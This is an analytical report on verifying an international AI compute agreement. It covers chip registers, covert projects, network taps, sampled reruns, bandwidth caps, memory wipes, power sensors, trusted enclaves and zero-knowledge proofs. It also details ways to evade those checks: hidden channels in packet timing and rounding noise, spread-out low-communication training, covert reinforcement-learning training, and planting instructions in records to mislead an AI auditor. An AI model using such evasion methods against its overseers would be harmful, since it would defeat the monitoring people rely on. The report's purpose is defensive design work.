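Small sites matter because a developer can train one model across several of them. Google trained its Gemini models in more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Even if splitting the chips raised the cost by 30 per cent, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Alexander points out that the largest successful decentralised training run so far was only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Decentralised projects use much slower connections than Google, which linked large sites with its own fast network. Hidden sites would have to manage with slow connections or acquire fast ones without attracting attention.

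This is one of three reasons why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. The second is that chips are closer to what the agreement regulates. A rule that opened every medium-sized data centre to inspection would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, most of them without AI chips and some running classified government networks. The third is that few factories make the chips, so inspectors can start counting there. Scher and Thiergart still recommend doing both, and think searching for buildings could work if the agreement only had to cover sites with more than about 50,000 chips. The MIRI draft's threshold is far lower, at 16 H100s, so an agreement with that threshold would depend almost entirely on the chip inventory.

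People may notice undeclared chips that satellites cannot detect. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept communications, and an agreement could protect whistleblowers and give inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowing and interviews to be effective because both have strong precedents and people can report on chip production and development practices as well as buildings. They also suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to advanced AI or chipmaking. If several disappeared from public life at the same time, inspectors would have reason to ask what they were working on.

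Suppose 200 people know about a covert project and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 87 per cent. If the individual chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 per cent in a year and takes ten years to reach about 86 per cent. Governments choose people for secret work partly because they are unlikely to talk, and can tell most of them very little, so the 0.1 per cent figure may be more realistic. A report also has to be credible. Inspectors can check a report that names a building, but a rumour may only add to the false alarms.

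### How much could stay hidden

Plan A's estimates imply that only a small share of compute would be hidden. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the parties could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99 per cent of the computing capacity relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. Both figures come from the same project, so they are not independent evidence.

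The AI Futures Project explains its method in a supplement on covert projects, and a reader commenting on the project's post *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes the main result. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both the diversion and the American search for it were competently run, China would end up with between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A project member replied that the estimate does not yet account for the chance of detecting the covert project later.

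The supplement's range does not support Alexander's claim that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under audit. The range, as the reader quotes it, is a share of the world's chips rather than China's. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 9 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If it had the same share when the deal began, 1.4 per cent of the world's capacity would be about 15 per cent of China's.

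Smuggling is another reason for caution. Epoch AI believes smugglers brought 3 per cent of the world's capacity to China, which is about twice the top of Plan A's range. The estimate could still be right, because much of the smuggled hardware may be in large commercial data centres that China would declare or the United States could find. But because the chips were smuggled, customer records alone would not be enough to trace them. The range also depends on a competent American search, and recent enforcement of export controls gives limited reason to expect one.

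### How long a covert project would need

Against the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade to a decisive advantage, a simple calculation gives a much shorter time for a more modest achievement. Suppose the amount of computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year. The hidden 1.5 per cent can then do what the whole original stock could have done after t years, where

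rᵗ = 1 / 0.015, so t = ln(66.7) / ln(r).

At the threefold rate cited earlier, t is about 3.8 years. Scher and Thiergart warn that automating AI research could raise this rate. If it doubled to sixfold, t would be 2.3 years. Reducing the hidden share lengthens t by less than one might expect.

| Share of the original stock that is hidden | Requirement falls 1.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
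|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent | 10.4 years | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.25 per cent | 14.8 years | 5.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

If progress is threefold a year, finding 99.9 per cent of the chips instead of 98.5 per cent adds only two and a half years. Slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year adds more than six years, even if 1.5 per cent of the chips stay hidden.

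The decade estimate depends on such a slowdown. Plan A would strictly limit new algorithms and let licensed companies advance mainly by adding chips. The project's member said in the same discussion that this is because a covert project can copy a better algorithm but not a data centre. The plan also requires companies to publish the research behind their models, so the covert project could use any efficient method they discovered. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* proposes encouraging algorithms that work well only at large scale, which would help a small project less. It also lists as an open question how much software progress would slow if governments restricted large experiments. If the effect were small, governments might have to limit the total number of chips instead.

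A reader asked what would stop the covert project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. The reply was that research also takes computing power. Its best guess was that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would take six times as long (with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8). Suppose that half of the world's chips would otherwise be used for AI research and that an unrestricted explosion would take one year. A covert project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would have about 3 per cent of that research compute. If each tenfold cut in compute slows the explosion by the same factor, the project's explosion would take about 15 years, or about 7 at the lower end of the interval.

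That result depends on what the covert project is compared with. Suppose instead that a single company with a tenth of the world's chips could have had its intelligence explosion in a year. The covert project would then have about a seventh of that company's compute and would need between four and five years. In practice companies learn from one another, so the right comparison is probably between the two.

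The two calculations also have different end points. Matching what the world's chips could once do would not necessarily give a state a decisive advantage, because the licensed companies would have advanced since then. But no developer ever trained a model on all the world's chips. If the largest run before the deal used a tenth of them, the hidden project could match it in under two years at threefold progress. It could save more time by stealing a finished model, and the AI Futures Project is unsure how early governments could tell whether they had made such theft impossible. Hidden chips also wear out, which would slow a project that could not replace them.

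A decade is therefore a reasonable estimate if governments have slowed research on algorithms, but it is a poor basis for planning if they have only counted the chips. The project's team describes its model as a best guess and says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

### The objection to surveillance

Some critics think tracking chips would create a worse problem than it solves. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog called Plan A "an unprecedented intrusion of the government" into the economy and research, and feared it would let the American and Chinese governments monitor all computing in real time.

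Alexander replies that the rules would apply to an industry and hardly affect the public. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, much as makers and sellers of addictive medicines such as Xanax already do in the United States. Those rules cause a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but they have not produced a police state. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few per cent. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, and no government could assemble that many in secret.

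He accepts that the plan has real drawbacks. From 2030 it would ban companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to tax them or require them to use chips that cannot train AI. The plan would also eventually let either the United States or China halt any chip in a licensed data centre. That would give each country a great deal of power over an economy that depends on AI, even if nobody was reading private messages.

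The comparison with medicines is convincing for factories and large data centres, but it does not cover the search for covert projects, which may involve tracking and questioning individual researchers. It also weakens as training requires less computation. If the computation needed to match today's frontier models fell threefold a year, the share of the world's phones and computers required would drop from 5–10 per cent to 0.2–0.4 per cent in three years. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring could infringe privacy rights if it had to extend to consumer hardware. Governments could delay the need for this by slowing research on algorithms, but they would then have to monitor researchers more closely.

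## Checking what declared chips are used for

Counting the chips at a declared site does not show what they are used for. If the owner says a data centre runs only inference, an inspector walking past the racks cannot tell whether this is true, because the same machines can also train new models. The owner could settle the question by opening its records, but these contain customers' messages and the weights of valuable models, which it would not want a rival to see.

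Naci Cankaya of MIRI proposes a way to test such a claim in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from June 2026. He calls the chips' owner the "prover" and the party that wants evidence the "verifier", and assumes both are states with excellent hackers. Nobody has built the whole system, but researchers have tested some of its parts, along with cheaper checks that reveal less.

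### Recording the traffic

When a user sends a question to a chatbot running at the site, the question travels down a fibre-optic cable to a pod, a group of up to a few hundred linked chips, and the answer comes back along the same cable. A network tap on the cable copies everything that passes. Taps are ordinary equipment. Deutsche Börse, for instance, uses 60 devices to tap and record traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt.

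The tap in Cankaya's design turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data and that nobody can turn back into the data. Only the hashes leave the building. The prover receives them too, and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sends out nothing else. The prover also stores the full traffic and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which piece of work.

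The prover's manifest may contain lies, but the prover cannot later rewrite the traffic to match them, because the new version would have different hashes. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater has to evade future detection methods as well as current ones. This helps deter cheating but does little to detect it promptly.

A cheater could still hide messages in the timing of the data packets or in their headers, where a later check of the hashes would miss them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that removes both channels. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Engineers still need to validate the design, and attackers need to try to break it. Ulyssean and Amodo Design already have prototypes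 of simpler physical taps, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026).

Fingerprints are only raw evidence, as Cankaya and colleagues say, and somebody still has to judge it.

### Rerunning a sample

Some time later the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them to an isolated facility inside the prover's data centre. The prover must supply the traffic behind those hashes, the matching entries in the manifest and the settings needed to repeat the work. The facility recalculates the hashes to confirm it has the original traffic. It then runs the declared model on the recorded question and compares the result with the recorded answer. If the two match, and the model and its code are on an approved list, that piece of work was inference.

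This catches training indirectly. Operators who trained a new model across several pods would have to send updates along the tapped cables, and no approved inference program would reproduce that traffic. They could keep the training inside one pod, but once they served the new model to users, its answers would not match a rerun of the approved one. To use the new model undetected, they would have to get its weights out of the building without using the tapped cables, so the system also depends on guards, cameras and shielding against radio signals.

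The facility can rerun only a small part of the traffic. If the verifier checks a random share s of all computations and the prover has run n illicit ones, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If the verifier checks a random 0.1 per cent of computations (s) and 1,000 computations are illicit (n), the chance of catching at least one is about 63 per cent. With 3,000 illicit computations, it is 95 per cent. The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict the sample and that checking an illicit computation always exposes it.

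A 63 per cent chance of detection is adequate here, because 1,000 computations the size of a chatbot request are far too few to train anything important. Suppose a long request takes about 10¹⁶ operations. A training run at the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations would then take 100 million computations of that size, and a verifier who checked one in a million would expect to check 100 of them. The prover might split the run into fewer, larger computations, so the rules would also have to limit the size of each one.

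Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 checks find no violation, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.1 per cent of the work was illicit. That holds whether the site handles a million requests a day or ten billion, so a larger site does not need a proportionally larger checking facility. A cheater who wants to stay in the agreement also has to escape detection in every check, because the verifier needs to catch only one violation.

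### When the rerun does not match

Cankaya distinguishes several ways a check can fail. It fails outright if the prover cannot produce the traffic or the traffic gives the wrong hash. If the computers in the facility disagree, they release no result, and the disagreement triggers an investigation. A rerun that produces a different answer from the one on record is harder to interpret, because the prover may have run something else, but may also have logged the wrong settings or had a technical fault.

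Rerunning the same computation honestly can give a different result, because AI chips round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. That order can depend on how many users' requests the chip is processing at once. A tiny difference may lead the model to choose a different word, after which the two answers diverge. A cheater could blame any mismatch on this noise, or use the noise to carry hidden messages.

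Cankaya argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that most of the noise is deterministic. If the prover records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the work was divided among chips and the number of requests in each batch, a rerun can follow the same order and match every bit. Only the batch size changes during normal service, so the extra record is one whole number per step. He demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using an emulator that does not need the same kind of chip. The emulator is slow because he did not optimise it. Operators must also avoid operations whose order depends on which part of a chip finishes first. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reportedly estimates that fully repeatable software reduces performance by about 5 per cent.

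DiFR, a method for checking inference despite such noise, tolerates small differences and flags those too large for noise to explain. The checker reads the finished answer in a single pass, which is much quicker than generating it again word by word, and compares it with what the declared model would have produced. According to Cankaya, this gives a pass or fail at high statistical confidence. It can also reveal that an operator has swapped in a version of the model with less precise weights. Exact matching is better where the parties can achieve it, because any tolerance leaves a cheater room to hide information.

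Even exact matching would not remove every false alarm. If one honest computation in a million went wrong, say because a cosmic ray flipped a bit, a facility making 10,000 checks a day would find such an error about once every 100 days. Repeating the check would clear up a fault in the facility but not one in the original run, because the wrong answer would already be on record. The parties would therefore have to measure the normal rate of faults before the agreement began and treat a rise above it as suspicious. Cankaya leaves negotiators to decide what an investigation involves but insists that it must end in a finding of either error or malice, because cheating would carry little risk if the cheater could always blame a malfunction.

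### Untrusted machines and leaked secrets

The facility handles the data that the prover most wants to protect. If it uses the prover's computers, the verifier can't trust the result, but the verifier's computers might leak the prover's secrets. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this problem, but Cankaya advises researchers to give the idea low priority. Attackers can tamper with a chip during manufacture by altering its chemical treatment, without adding circuits, and even an electron microscope can hardly detect the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rivals could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

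His alternative uses at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same inputs, and no result leaves until their outputs agree. The only components both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as glass splitters that copy a beam of light and data diodes that let data travel in only one direction. If the verifier cannot build a trustworthy machine powerful enough to run a large model, it can use a simple trusted computer to direct an ordinary AI server. The server receives the input but not the recorded output, so a sabotaged server cannot fake a match.

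The facility would normally release only the hashes it had checked. Some rules, such as a ban on using AI for covert influence campaigns, need more judgement. For these, an AI auditor could read the records and return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", as in an existing protocol called Agentic Witnessing. But a cheater might plant instructions in the records to mislead the auditor.

Even a result this small can leak information. A device could be rigged to fail, revealing one bit each time, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of faults. Information could also leak through radio waves and power lines. He thinks keeping these leaks below a few kilobits a second would be much easier than stopping them entirely.

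At one kilobit a second, a model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak. A 10-kilobyte description of a valuable training method would take 80 seconds. Slow leaks are tolerable for weights but not for ideas or private messages, so the facility needs stricter isolation than the rest of the site. It might fill only three server racks, which makes heavy guarding practical. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends similar partitions and data diodes for protecting models from foreign governments and says builders could use proven technology. But a site that must also let a rival check its work is harder to secure.

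### Limiting the bandwidth

A cheaper method limits the amount of traffic without inspecting its contents. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips work on different data and then combine their results, so that every copy of the model receives the same update. These updates are about as large as the model. During inference, the groups exchange little data because each can answer questions on its own. A limit on the data entering and leaving each rack could therefore permit inference while making training very slow.

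Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second on traffic between two linked machines, each with two A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Training small language models sent 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, roughly 100,000 times less. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second, and video generation needed less. The only permitted activity that exceeded the limit was loading a model at the start. They suggest allowing rare bursts, or loading models through a server that the verifier trusts.

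The effect should be much larger for a frontier model. An update to a trillion parameters at one byte each is a terabyte, which takes about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. If each training step would otherwise take 10 seconds, the limit makes the run about 10,000 times slower.

Low-communication training greatly reduces that margin. In one method, DiLoCo, each group of chips trains alone for many steps before it exchanges an update. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin set the exchanges 500 steps apart, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the run, because the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. A more careful cheater could spread each exchange out, but under a fixed limit of 1 megabyte a second, sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. By their figures the ordinary run took roughly an hour and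 a half, so the limit would still have slowed this small run about 20-fold.

Other methods also compress the updates. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them to 1/146 of their full-precision size. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same compression would leave 27 gigabytes to send after every five minutes of computing. The table shows the resulting slowdown if the chips sit idle during each exchange.

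| Training method | Limit of 10 MB/s per rack | Limit of 125 MB/s per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Full update after each 10-second step | About 10,000-fold | About 800-fold |
| Compressed update after 30 steps | About 10-fold | Less than twofold |

Nobody has shown that such heavy compression works for a trillion-parameter model. Covenant-72B used only 20 copies of the model, and a frontier project would need thousands. Still, a patient government might accept a tenfold slowdown. At 125 megabytes a second, the government could avoid any delay by computing during the exchanges.

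The higher limit comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology. The company set the limit high enough to leave ample room for images and other bulky requests, but still estimates that training would take at least 350 times as long. That estimate is for a model of 60 trillion parameters, which the company puts at about ten times the size of today's largest. Training it would need around 480 terabytes of fast memory, while a rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.5 terabytes. Developers would therefore have to split the model across dozens of racks that constantly exchange intermediate results. Lucid Computing would make this exchange harder still by sending each request to a randomly chosen rack, so that one rack could not reliably pass its work to the next.

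By the same calculation, a trillion-parameter model would need only about 8 terabytes, so it would fit in one rack and avoid most of these difficulties. The design is therefore much better suited to an agreement that bans record-breaking models than to the MIRI draft, whose cap is far lower. The 350-fold figure is uncertain, because Lucid Computing took it from an AI-generated analysis and has not yet built the system or let anyone attack it.

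Any such limit also needs secure equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own monitor "trivially spoofable" because it is software running on the prover's machines. It also samples traffic only every 15 seconds, so a cheater could try to send data between samples. A physical limiter on each cable would be more trustworthy, as long as guards could stop anyone from adding another cable.

### The blurred line between training and inference

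Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, is a problem for all these checks. Much of its computation is inference, used to generate the attempts. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that developers could generate attempts with 95 per cent of their compute, under full monitoring, and secretly use the remaining 5 per cent to train better models on them. Every test at the monitored site would correctly identify the work there as inference, even though its outputs were being used for training.

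The developers would then have to bring the improved weights back to the site to generate better attempts. A limit on incoming traffic would slow this, although some methods, such as LoRA, change only a small fraction of the weights, so the developers would have much less to send. Rerunning samples is a stronger defence, because answers from unapproved weights would not match the rerun. But the developers could keep collecting attempts from the old, approved model and secretly train on them, with diminishing returns. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither reinforcement learning nor LoRA, and they are unsure whether bandwidth limits would stop either.

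Negotiators would have to decide whether an agreement should treat the mass production of training attempts as inference, because no instrument can settle that question. A rule that simply permits inference would allow the practice. Negotiators could limit how many attempts a site may generate for training, but the verifier would then need to examine the questions and answers, and the bandwidth limit would lose its privacy advantage.

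### Wiping the memory

A bandwidth limit does not stop a rack from training on its own for weeks and exchanging only small updates. The verifier could disrupt this by requiring the operator to erase each rack's memory periodically and then reload only approved models. The operator would have to erase all of the rack's memory at the same time, since otherwise it could preserve forbidden data by moving it between devices.

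To prove that the erasure is complete, the rack fills its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time for each reply. If the operator has kept other data, some of the numbers will be missing and the rack will have to recalculate them. In the system tested by the engineering firm Amodo Design, recalculation takes at least 65,536 steps, but the processor can complete only about 40,900 in the millisecond allowed.

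In the first test, according to Amodo Design's own write-up, *Memory Wipes*, the firm's engineers wiped a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer. They cleared more than 1.9 of its 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of the attached drive. They also measured how fast a server with H200 chips could calculate the numbers. From this they estimated that wiping a GB200 tray, one of the units that slide into a rack, would take 43 minutes if they ignored its disks. Second-hand accounts of the test say instead that wiping a rack took about 24 hours.

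The 24-hour estimate extrapolates from a single disk. Filling a one-terabyte drive took an hour and 35 minutes because it wrote at an average of about 160 megabytes a second, far below the advertised 4,000. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take a full day to fill. Writing to several drives at once might be faster, but the engineers have not tested this yet.

Estimates of how much would remain unwiped also differ. Amodo Design expects less than a gigabyte, mainly the basic software that the machine needs to keep running. That is too little space for even the compressed 27-gigabyte update from the earlier example. One reader of the write-up estimated about 110 terabytes per rack, because drives contain spare capacity that ordinary software cannot reach but that a government could unlock by reprogramming them. That much space could hold more than ten copies of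 everything needed to resume training a trillion-parameter model.

Keeping disks out of the racks would deal with both the delay and the spare capacity. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would then take up about 3 per cent of a rack's working time. That looks acceptable, but nobody has yet tested a wipe on an actual rack of AI chips.

### Sensors and on-chip reports

One advantage of power meters is that an inspector can attach them outside the machines. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, because the chips must also calculate how to change each weight. The extra computation uses extra energy, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that a cheater can move that energy use around but not remove it.

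A verifier can learn little from a power reading without also knowing how much text the chips processed, because a site that draws a lot of power may just be answering many requests. Records from a network tap make the reading more useful, since the operator would need to explain a large gap between the energy used and the answers delivered.

Patterns in power draw can also help distinguish training from inference. Training repeats nearly the same step, while a server handling many users' requests has no regular pattern. In the simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), inference produced more power fluctuation than training in the frequency range of interest, but its pattern was about ten times less distinct. A real cheater could alter the pattern. One sceptic had an AI system schedule the steps of a genuine training run so that the chip's power draw traced the outline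 of a reclining man fairly well. Power readings might therefore help inspectors choose sites for closer inspection, but they would be poor evidence for an accusation.

Some chips can also provide evidence of what they are running. They contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps data encrypted and prevents even the machine's owner from looking inside. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains how this area produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that it is running the expected code. This could confirm what a chip is doing without exposing users' messages or the model's weights. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests using trusted execution environments to enforce safety rules without collecting users' chats.

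The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that makes it. Attackers have repeatedly broken these protected areas, and China might reasonably fear that an American chipmaker had kept a way to forge the signatures. On-chip reports therefore work much better for a regulator checking companies in its own country than for two rival states, at least until somebody can build a chip that both trust. Another proposal would add a small chip to monitor memory traffic, but it raises the same suspicion about who made that chip.

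### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The prover could show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights, and the verifier's computers would never handle the secret data. Cankaya would replace the isolated facility with such proofs if they required little enough computation.

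Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation. ZKML, an early system, took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one run of a model with 81 million parameters. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). With random sampling, the prover only has to prove the computations that the verifier picks, which weakens many researchers' conclusion that the technique is impractical for frontier models. Cankaya applied the zkLLM figure to a site with 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day.

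| Chips making proofs | Share of the site | Proofs a day | Illicit share ruled out, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | About 110 | Above 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | About 1,100 | Above 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | About 11,000 | Above 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | About 108,000 | Above 0.0028% |

If 100 chips made proofs for a day without a failure, the site could still be doing illicit work equal to the output of up to about 56 chips, assuming all requests are the same size. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation, so the same assurance would require 1,000 chips, or half a per cent of the site's total.

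These figures are more encouraging than the usual verdict, but they are extrapolated from a small model and based on requests of modest length. Existing systems also prove a whole-number version of the calculation. Its results differ slightly from those of a real AI chip, and a cheater could hide some information in the difference. Nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce the chip's exact rounding inside a proof. Programming mistakes could also let a proof system accept a false statement without anybody noticing.

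*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports proofs that take milliseconds instead of minutes. Because two models with sufficiently different outputs must also differ in their internal activity, a verifier can check parts of that activity instead of the whole calculation. One of the paper's protocols assumes that two servers do the work and at least one is honest. If the same government controlled both servers, a foreign verifier could not rely on that assumption.

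These systems all deal with inference. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are harder, because runs are far longer and the weights change at every step. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, dispute the view that such proofs are out of reach. They aim for a proof that shows how much compute a run used and whether the developer followed the declared procedure, with an overhead of only a few per cent. Such a proof would allow an agreement to cap the size of training runs instead of banning training at a site altogether.

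A proof could simply show that a program was approved, but the parties would then have to approve every program in advance. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes proving the more general claim that a site's work is compartmentalised. This means the work divides into separate pieces, each of which needs only a small input and a limited amount of computation. Inference has this property because one user's answer does not depend on another's. Frontier training lacks it because every step builds on all the earlier ones.

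A request of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, while repeating a single training step on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, would also require the current weights and other stored results, some 10 to 20 terabytes in all. A rule that limited each piece of work to a few megabytes of new input would therefore exclude training, which needs several million times more, without the verifier learning which program the site was running. The paper argues that no site could pass its tests while carrying out a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to evade them. If that holds up, the prover could rerun the samples on its own machines, which would remove most of the worry about leaked secrets. Reinforcement learning remains a difficulty because its attempts are small, separate pieces of work.

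### Matching the deployed model to the tested one

An agreement may let companies deploy a model only after it has passed safety tests. The verifier then has to know that users are getting the same model. Evaluators can record a hash of the model's weights when they test it. If the operator later changes even one weight, the hash will be different.

The hash shows only that a file has not changed, and the operator might serve users from another file. Rerunning a random sample of answers with the tested weights would reveal this, because answers from a different model would not match. DiFR could be used where exact reruns are impossible, and would detect when an operator had tested the full model but deployed a less precise copy to save money.

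Attestation is simpler where both sides trust the chips. Microsoft's Azure cloud already runs an inference service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user's question). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a public body could use a similar arrangement to show which model assessed its grant applications. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google's and Amazon's main services do not yet offer customers such evidence, although the underlying hardware is available.

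The same weights can behave very differently with other instructions or access to more tools, so Cankaya wants the approved list to cover the system prompt and surrounding software as well as the model. A strict list would be a nuisance for companies that adjust their products every week, since each change would need fresh approval.

Companies also keep training models after testing them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system called AFTUNE that could document these changes. AFTUNE divides a model into blocks of layers, records the values that pass between them during training, and gives the customer hashes of the records. The customer can later choose which blocks and training steps to have checked. These checks could show that a new version came from the tested one by the declared method, but evaluators would still have to test the new version, because a little more training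 can change what a model will do.

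## How verification would improve with time, and how the need for it would change

Many of the checks on declared chips exist only as designs or prototypes, so what the parties could verify would depend on when their agreement began. The danger they were guarding against would change too, because the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing.

### What inspectors could use, and when

If the United States and China signed an agreement tomorrow, they could use satellites, customer records, power meters and human inspectors to count chips at declared sites and confirm that a site is switched off. An idle data centre draws little power and gives off little heat, so an inspector can check that it is idle with a meter on the supply cable, without access to customers' messages or model weights. A rule that lets a site run finished models but not train new ones is much harder to check with the same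 tools. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that others need new equipment. The United Nations brief makes a similar distinction between controlling where AI hardware goes and changing how engineers design it.

Network taps and recomputation would come next. Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the monitoring technology for licensed data centres is one to two years away, which from July 2026 means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The estimate comes from the plan's supporters, and Alexander has recommended grants to organisations building the equipment. Some of the parts are already on sale, including fibre-optic signal splitters, which suppliers sell in volume (Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*). Cankaya expects the devices that scrub hidden messages from the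 traffic to cause less disruption on the cables that enter and leave a cluster than on the faster cables between its machines, so the inner cables would probably get them later.

New secure chips and zero-knowledge proofs that need little computation are further off. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning samples in an isolated facility first and switching to proofs only if they mature. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, gives a fairly hopeful outlook for proofs. They are taking less computation to produce, and producing them in real time looks more plausible in the coming years.

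| Method | Estimated time | Who made the estimate, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Register of existing chips | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart, from published work and talks with experts |
| Taps and recomputation at licensed sites | One to two years | The AI Futures Project's supporters, from its technical plan |
| Rules on AI in data centres generally | A few years of serious effort | *Verification for International AI Governance*, from a survey of possible methods |
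| Dependable location reports from chips | Two to four years | Scher and Thiergart, mostly to allow for security work |
| Secure cases for existing chips | Two to three years | Scher and Thiergart, including a year for production and fitting |
| Secure chips in most of the world's stock | More than a year after they become available | Scher and Thiergart, allowing for new chips to outnumber old ones |
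| Zero-knowledge proofs of frontier training | No date | Peigné and colleagues, who list thirteen open problems |

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in 2024 and call them rough. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, which won a best-paper award at a technical governance workshop in 2026, has since removed much of the doubt about whether a verifier could reproduce a chip's rounding exactly. But most of the estimates cover only the time needed to develop a working device, and installing it in hundreds of data centres would take longer.

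### Seventeen pieces of engineering

Amodo Design, the engineering firm that tested memory wipes, has reviewed the work that Plan A's taps and recomputation would require, dividing it into 17 workstreams and grading each one. According to the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for the same approach, 4 workstreams were graded as active, 6 as not started, 7 as not on track and 1, memory wipes, as uncertain. Those numbers add up to 18, but the documentation lists only 17 workstreams, so one of the counts is probably too high by one. With that correction, 12 or 13 of the 17 had not started or were not on track.

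The active work includes methods for rerunning a model's answers despite small differences between machines, which a few researchers can test on ordinary servers. Work on new kinds of tap and a fully reproducible set of inference software had not started. The security of the recomputation servers, the devices that block hidden signals and the protection of inspection reports from tampering were not on track. Friedman reads the assessment similarly, and adds physical inspection and large-scale monitoring to the core work that is missing or late. These are the parts a hostile government would attack, so good results from the algorithms are little indication of how soon the whole system would be ready.

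If Plan A needs all 17 workstreams, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready within two years, the chance that all of them will be ready by then is about 17 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance overall, each workstream would need a chance of nearly 99 per cent. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a well-funded programme would help all the workstreams at once and engineers could replace some of them. For instance, keeping disks out of the racks would avoid the slowest part of a memory wipe. Still, although a determined effort might succeed in one or two years, negotiators probably could not rely on that timetable.

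*Fides* uses software to address seven of the workstreams directly, but six others consist entirely of physical work, such as installing taps and shielding rooms against leaks. In its demonstration, a simulated device runs one covert training step during each period of supposed inference. A single audit has about a 46 per cent chance of catching it, and ten audits raise that to more than 99.7 per cent. The activity records are synthetic, so the demonstration confirms the sampling arithmetic but does not test it in a real data centre.

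### Pilots and funding

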